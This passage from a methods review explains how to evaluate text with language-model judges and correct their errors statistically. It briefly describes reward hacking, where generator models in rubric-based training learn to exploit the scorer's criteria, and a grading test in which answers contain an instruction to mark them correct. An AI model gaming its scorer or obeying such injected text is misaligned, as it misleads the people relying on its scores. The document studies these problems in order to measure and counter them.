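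Yang and colleagues omitted a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut earned points every time. They scored all replies to a prompt on the same remaining criteria to keep the rewards comparable. Omitting about half of the criteria raised the average score that Claude gave the 8B model over the last third of training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. Omitting 60% was slightly worse than omitting none on medical questions. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the replies was worse still, perhaps because it concentrated training on the criteria that the model was learning to exploit.

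Stopping training earlier would have worked better than either. With no criteria omitted, the science model peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the later average with half the criteria omitted. It is hard to know when to stop, because the training reward keeps rising. Yang and colleagues could see the peak only because Claude scored the replies every 20 steps.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second scorer. The generator writes replies with the rubric in its prompt, and a program compares the probability the generator assigns to those replies with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the generator learns to write as if it had seen the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 or higher and peaked within 100 steps of them. With GPT-4o-mini as the training scorer, it levelled off or reversed partway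 through training, while the reward was still rising.

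## How can a study separate the text from the scorer?

A researcher who finds a gap between two generators' scores can first run checks that need no human labels. These checks can reveal a faulty scorer but cannot show that a scorer is right. To show that, people have to label some of the texts, and the researcher can then use those labels to correct the scores.

### Checks without human labels

The simplest check is to rescore the same texts with a scorer from another model family. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of deep-research systems, Google's system led OpenAI's by 7.2 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge (p = 0.003) and by 3.9 points with Gemini 3 Flash (p = 0.219). To test whether the judges disagree, a study can calculate how much the lead differs between them on each question, then check whether the average difference is clearly above or below zero. Comparing the two p-values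 isn't enough, because a lead that is not statistically significant may still be real.

A swap also shows which criteria people should look at first. The two judges disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, compared with 14–15% of those about enumeration or depth.

If the gap vanishes or reverses with the second scorer, it depended on the first scorer. If it persists, it may be real, or both scorers may make the same error.

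The renaming check described earlier can also test a gap between two generators' scores. A researcher gives the answer options neutral names, such as A and B, and rescores both generators' texts. If both rates rise by five points, the names affect the scores but not the gap. If only one rises, the gap depends on the names. The researcher should also repeat the original request unchanged to see how much the scores vary without renaming. This check cannot show which version is more accurate, since neutral names sometimes make a scorer worse.

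A researcher can also score texts of known quality. Rao and Callison-Burch built CHARM-100, which contains 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with intended labels on six criteria. Some replies are good on one criterion and bad on another, such as those that are naturally written but factually wrong, so a scorer that judges only overall quality will make mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash recognised 70% of the replies meant to be too brief but only 14% of those meant to be too long, so a study that relied on it would miss most of the overlong replies. The intended labels can also be wrong. When Rao and Callison-Burch had 50 of the conversations relabelled, the mean kappa with the intended labels was 0.69.

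Scoring obviously bad texts can reveal gross failures, though a scorer that passes this test may still overlook subtle faults. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, replaced students' answers to science questions with a fixed text, such as "I don't know" or an instruction to mark the answer correct. Qwen 2.5 72B rejected more than 90% of these. In some of the cases it didn't reject, the whole answer was the word "solution", and the model filled in the missing justification from the reference answer.

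A researcher can test whether a scorer treats two generators alike by planting the same fault in both generators' replies. For example, they could delete the advice to call an ambulance from 100 replies by each generator and count how often the scorer still marks the advice as present. If that happens 10 times for one generator and 25 times for the other, a gap in their ordinary scores may come partly from the scorer. The result applies only to the kind of fault planted.

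### Conclusions that depend on the annotating model

Replacing one scorer with another tests only one alternative. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from social science with 18 language models and several prompts. It then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Comparing texts from two generators is the same kind of test.

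GPT-4o's labels led to a different conclusion from the human labels 31% of the time. This figure averages the rates for two kinds of hypothesis. When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time. When the human labels showed a significant difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. The smallest models were wrong about 50% of the time, hardly better than random labels (53%). All these models are now old, and most of the texts were written by people, so the rates may not apply to current rubric scorers.

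Baumann and colleagues found that even accurate labels can lead to wrong conclusions. On one task, the labels had an F1 of 0.96 but led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. Errors were most common for p-values near 0.05, where some are unavoidable because a shift from 0.04 to 0.06 changes the conclusion. Many errors also occurred far from that threshold.

A researcher could usually get a particular result by choosing the model and prompt. At least one combination produced a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses with no true difference, and a significant difference in the opposite direction for 68% of the true differences. A reader who sees only the chosen combination cannot detect this selection. Researchers can make it harder by registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination they tried.

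### Correcting a rate with human labels

For a yes/no criterion, human labels allow a researcher to estimate two rates. Sensitivity is the share of met criteria that the scorer marks as met, and specificity is the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. Together they determine the rate that the scorer reports:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

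Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the earlier example of dangerous advice, the scorer had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and it flagged 6.7% of replies. The formula gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017/0.85 = 0.02, which is the true rate of 2%.

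In practice, the researcher has only estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If the scorer has graded a very large number of texts, the standard error is approximately

√((1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where θ is the true rate, q₁ is sensitivity, q₀ is specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of human-labelled texts that do and do not meet the criterion. With 100 of each, the standard error in the example is 2.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 7%. The corrected estimate is right on average, but a single study could not tell a rate of 2% from one of 6%.

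Sometimes it is better to ignore the scorer and calculate the rate from the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculate that, when sensitivity and specificity are equal, the corrected score is more precise than the human-only estimate only if both exceed about 85%. Even at 90%, it is more precise only for true rates between 17% and 83%. On Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers, none of the seven scorers they tested was accurate enough to improve on the human labels, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough, so whether a scorer helps depends on the task as well as the model.

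### One correction for several generators

A researcher can safely reuse one set of sensitivity and specificity estimates in the Rogan–Gladen formula only if the scorer makes errors at the same rates on every generator. Suppose two generators each truly meet 60% of criteria and the scorer's sensitivity is 0.95 for both, but its false positive rate is 10% for generator A and 25% for generator B. Using the same estimates for both would make B appear to meet more criteria than A.

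| | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Reported rate | 61% | 67% | 6 points |
| After one shared correction | 56.1% | 63.9% | 7.7 points |
| After separate corrections | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The shared correction, which uses the average false positive rate of 17.5%, makes the false gap larger because it divides every gap, real or not, by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.775 here. It also can't change the order of the generators.

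Scoring more texts would not remove the false six-point gap either. With 2,000 independent verdicts per generator, a test on the raw scores would give it a p-value below 0.001. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against all tests on raw judge scores for this reason. In Arawjo's simulations of numerical scores, false findings were often most common when the judge and people agreed almost perfectly, probably because even a small bias becomes statistically significant when the judge has little random error.

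### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023. It starts from the human labels and uses the scorer to make the estimate more precise. In its later version, PPI++, the estimate is

estimate = H + λ × (S_rest − S_labelled)

where H is the average human label, S_labelled is the scorer's average on the same texts, and S_rest is its average on the texts that nobody labelled. The weight λ is 1 in the original method. PPI++ chooses it from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a poor scorer gets a weight near 0 and the estimate falls back on the human labels.

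Suppose people mark 60% of 200 randomly chosen replies as meeting a criterion, while the scorer marks 66% of those 200 and 67% of 2,000 others. With λ = 1, the estimate is 60 + (67 − 66), or 61%. The scorer's tendency to mark too many replies as meeting the criterion cancels out because it affects both of the scorer's averages. The remaining one-point adjustment accounts for the possibility that the 200 replies may have been slightly worse than the rest by chance.

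Labelled replies can be used to correct the scorer's results only if they are a random sample. If the researcher labels the first replies to arrive, or only those the scorer is unsure about, the scorer's errors on them may differ from its errors on the rest. Labels from an earlier project have the same problem. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, prediction-powered inference was biased when the true rate differed between the labelled texts and the others, but the Rogan–Gladen estimate was not, as long as sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

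The gain in precision depends on how closely the scorer's scores correlate with human labels. For generator B in the example above, 200 human labels alone give an interval of ±6.8 points. Adding the scores of 2,000 other replies narrows it to ±5.3, about the same as using 326 human labels alone. With unlimited scored texts and the best weight, the method multiplies the effective number of human labels by 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the scorer and the human labels. Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4, which multiplies the labels by 1.7, and too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2. The judges in Sunkavalli's study of Brazilian essays had correlations of 0.47 to 0.56, so the multiplier would be only 1.3 to 1.5. Arawjo's free software, evalstats, applies the method to nine common statistical tests and gives no results with fewer than 15 human labels.

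*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula for yes/no verdicts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared the two methods on exam questions, with Mistral Large judging whether answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B were correct. The exam's answer key gives the true gap between the two generators. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The separate Rogan–Gladen corrections used twice as many labelled answers as the other two methods.

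| Method | Biology (true lead +4.8) | Mathematics (true lead +0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the better generator's raw score was well below the other's, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. The PPI++ estimate had the right direction, but its interval did not contain the true value. The judge, Mistral, was too inaccurate. Its Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0 for a scorer that guesses and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

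The shared correction looked safer for mathematics, where J was 0.52 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma, a difference that could be due to chance. But it still produced a clearly negative lead where there was almost no gap. Failing to find a difference in J is therefore not enough to justify a shared correction.

### Design-based supervised learning

A researcher may also want to know whether two generators differ after adjusting for topic or length, which requires a regression. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning for this. A statistical model first predicts each text's human label from the scorer's output and other information, such as the text's length. To prevent a text's own label from influencing its prediction, the model learns from other texts. Each text then gets a corrected label:

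corrected label = g + (R/π) × (y − g)

Here g is the prediction and y is the human label. R is 1 if people labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the researcher selected it for labelling. The regression uses these corrected labels.

A text without a human label keeps the scorer's prediction, g, say 0.7. If people label one text in ten and mark a text with the same prediction as meeting the criterion, its corrected label is 0.7 + 10 × (1 − 0.7), or 3.7. The value is above 1 because the text also represents nine similar texts without human labels. R is 1 for a labelled text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that a text is labelled. On average, R/π equals 1, so g cancels out and even a badly biased scorer does not bias the result in large samples.

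This cancellation depends on random selection. Replies can have different probabilities of being selected, so the researcher can have people label half of the doubtful replies and a twentieth of the others. But the researcher must know every probability, and none can be zero.

In one of Egami and colleagues' simulations, the scorer's labels were 90% accurate, but the uncorrected regression's 95% intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. With real data on bills in the US Congress, the corrected estimates had about the right coverage, and their typical error was 14% lower than with human labels alone, or 31% lower when the language model saw five examples in its prompt. Poor scorers added little to the human labels. With 100 human labels, the typical error for the share of texts containing misinformation fell from 5.0 to 4.3 points, where the model was 78% accurate, but only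 from 5.0 to 4.9 for toxicity, where it was 57% accurate.

Baumann and colleagues were less positive about such corrections. Design-based supervised learning and a related method reduced the rate of false findings to about the intended level, compared with 30–38% when researchers simply mixed human and model labels. But they missed many more true differences, with the miss rate rising by 60 percentage points in some cases, partly because valid confidence intervals are wider. Using 1,000 human labels and no model labels worked better on average, with about 20% of conclusions wrong. Any correction already requires human labels, so researchers can report the human-only estimate next to the corrected one without further labeling.

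### Tests for replacing human annotators

Some studies test instead whether a language model can replace a human annotator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test in which at least three people label the same 50 to 100 texts. The researcher leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. The model gets a small allowance because it is cheaper than a person. It passes if, after this allowance and a correction for multiple tests, it does significantly better than at least half of the people.

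Often no single group of people has labelled every text. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) therefore draws three human labels at random for each text, replaces one with the model's label, and compares agreement in the all-human panel with agreement in the mixed panel. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. By default, the replacement may raise disagreement by at most 10%. For example, if the human panel's agreement is 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, so the test has to rule out a fall in agreement of more than 0.04.

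The models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. They passed in 95 with each model's best prompt, though trying several prompts also gives a weak model more chances to pass by luck. Results varied widely between tasks. For summary quality, replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement from 0.60 to 0.65, while replacing one with GPT-5.6 Luna lowered it to 0.52. About 100 texts were often enough for the test.

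Passing the test means little if people hardly agree with one another. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a model that labelled at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1, so they recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. The test also cannot detect errors that people and the model share.

Passing Calderon and colleagues' test also doesn't justify comparing generators on the model's labels. The scorer in the earlier example is right on 90% of verdicts overall, which might well beat an individual annotator, yet it creates a false gap of six points. Baumann and colleagues likewise found that models that passed the test could still lead to wrong conclusions. Running the test separately for each generator would catch some of these problems.

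### Deferring doubtful cases to people

A study can also use the scorer for clear cases and send doubtful ones to people. Deng and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 72B grade each student answer ten times and kept the grade only if enough runs agreed. The table compares the loosest and strictest rules they tried.

| Grading scheme | Share graded by the model | Accuracy on those answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 labels, loosest rule | 98.2% | 77.4% |
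| 2 labels, strictest rule | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| 5 labels, loosest rule | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| 5 labels, strictest rule | 54.0% | 64.1% |

With five labels, the strictest rule sends 46% of the answers to people. If people graded these perfectly, about 81% of all grades would be right. Sending a random 46% would give about 78%, so most of the improvement comes from the extra human grading rather than from choosing which answers to send. Agreement between runs cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

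Deferral can also introduce a new bias. If the scorer is unsure more often about one generator's replies, people will grade more of them, and the two generators will face different standards. The scorer's confident verdicts also remain uncorrected, as in the mixed labels that gave Baumann and colleagues 30–38% false findings. A researcher can solve this by also having people label a random sample of the replies it scored confidently and weighting all the human labels by their selection probabilities, as in design-based supervised learning.

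A scorer may also be allowed to answer "cannot assess" for a criterion, and how this answer is counted affects the total. Suppose a reply meets a criterion worth 10 points, fails one worth 2, and gets "cannot assess" on one worth 4. Rao and Callison-Burch's software can leave out the third criterion, which gives 10/12 (0.83), or count it as zero, which gives 10/16 (0.63).

### What a paper should report

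Current practice falls well short of these methods. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 85 papers that recommended language models for labelling text and found that 48 ignored validation. Arawjo cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

Fiedler gives a checklist for judge-based results, and Baumann and colleagues add rules on disclosure. Combined with the problems above, they suggest that a paper should report:

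- the rubric, the exact scorer version, the prompt and settings, the thresholds, and the rule for criteria the scorer could not assess;
- every scorer and prompt the researchers tried, and which of them they chose before seeing the results;
- how many texts people labelled for each generator, how the researchers selected them, and whether the graders saw the scorer's verdicts;
- sensitivity, specificity and J for each generator, and the difference in J between generators, all with intervals;
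- the raw rates, the corrected rates and the human-only rates, with the name of the correction and whether generators shared it;
- an interval for the gap between generators that covers uncertainty in both the scores and the human labels, and that treats all verdicts on the same prompt as related.

If J is low or differs between generators, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the correction with the most favourable result.

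A paper comparing generators A and B would report the raw rates of 61% and 67% and corrected rates close to 60% for both. With 2,000 scored replies and 300 human labels per generator, prediction-powered inference would give an interval of about ±6 points for the gap. If the estimated gap were zero, that interval would rule out a difference of ten points but not one of five.
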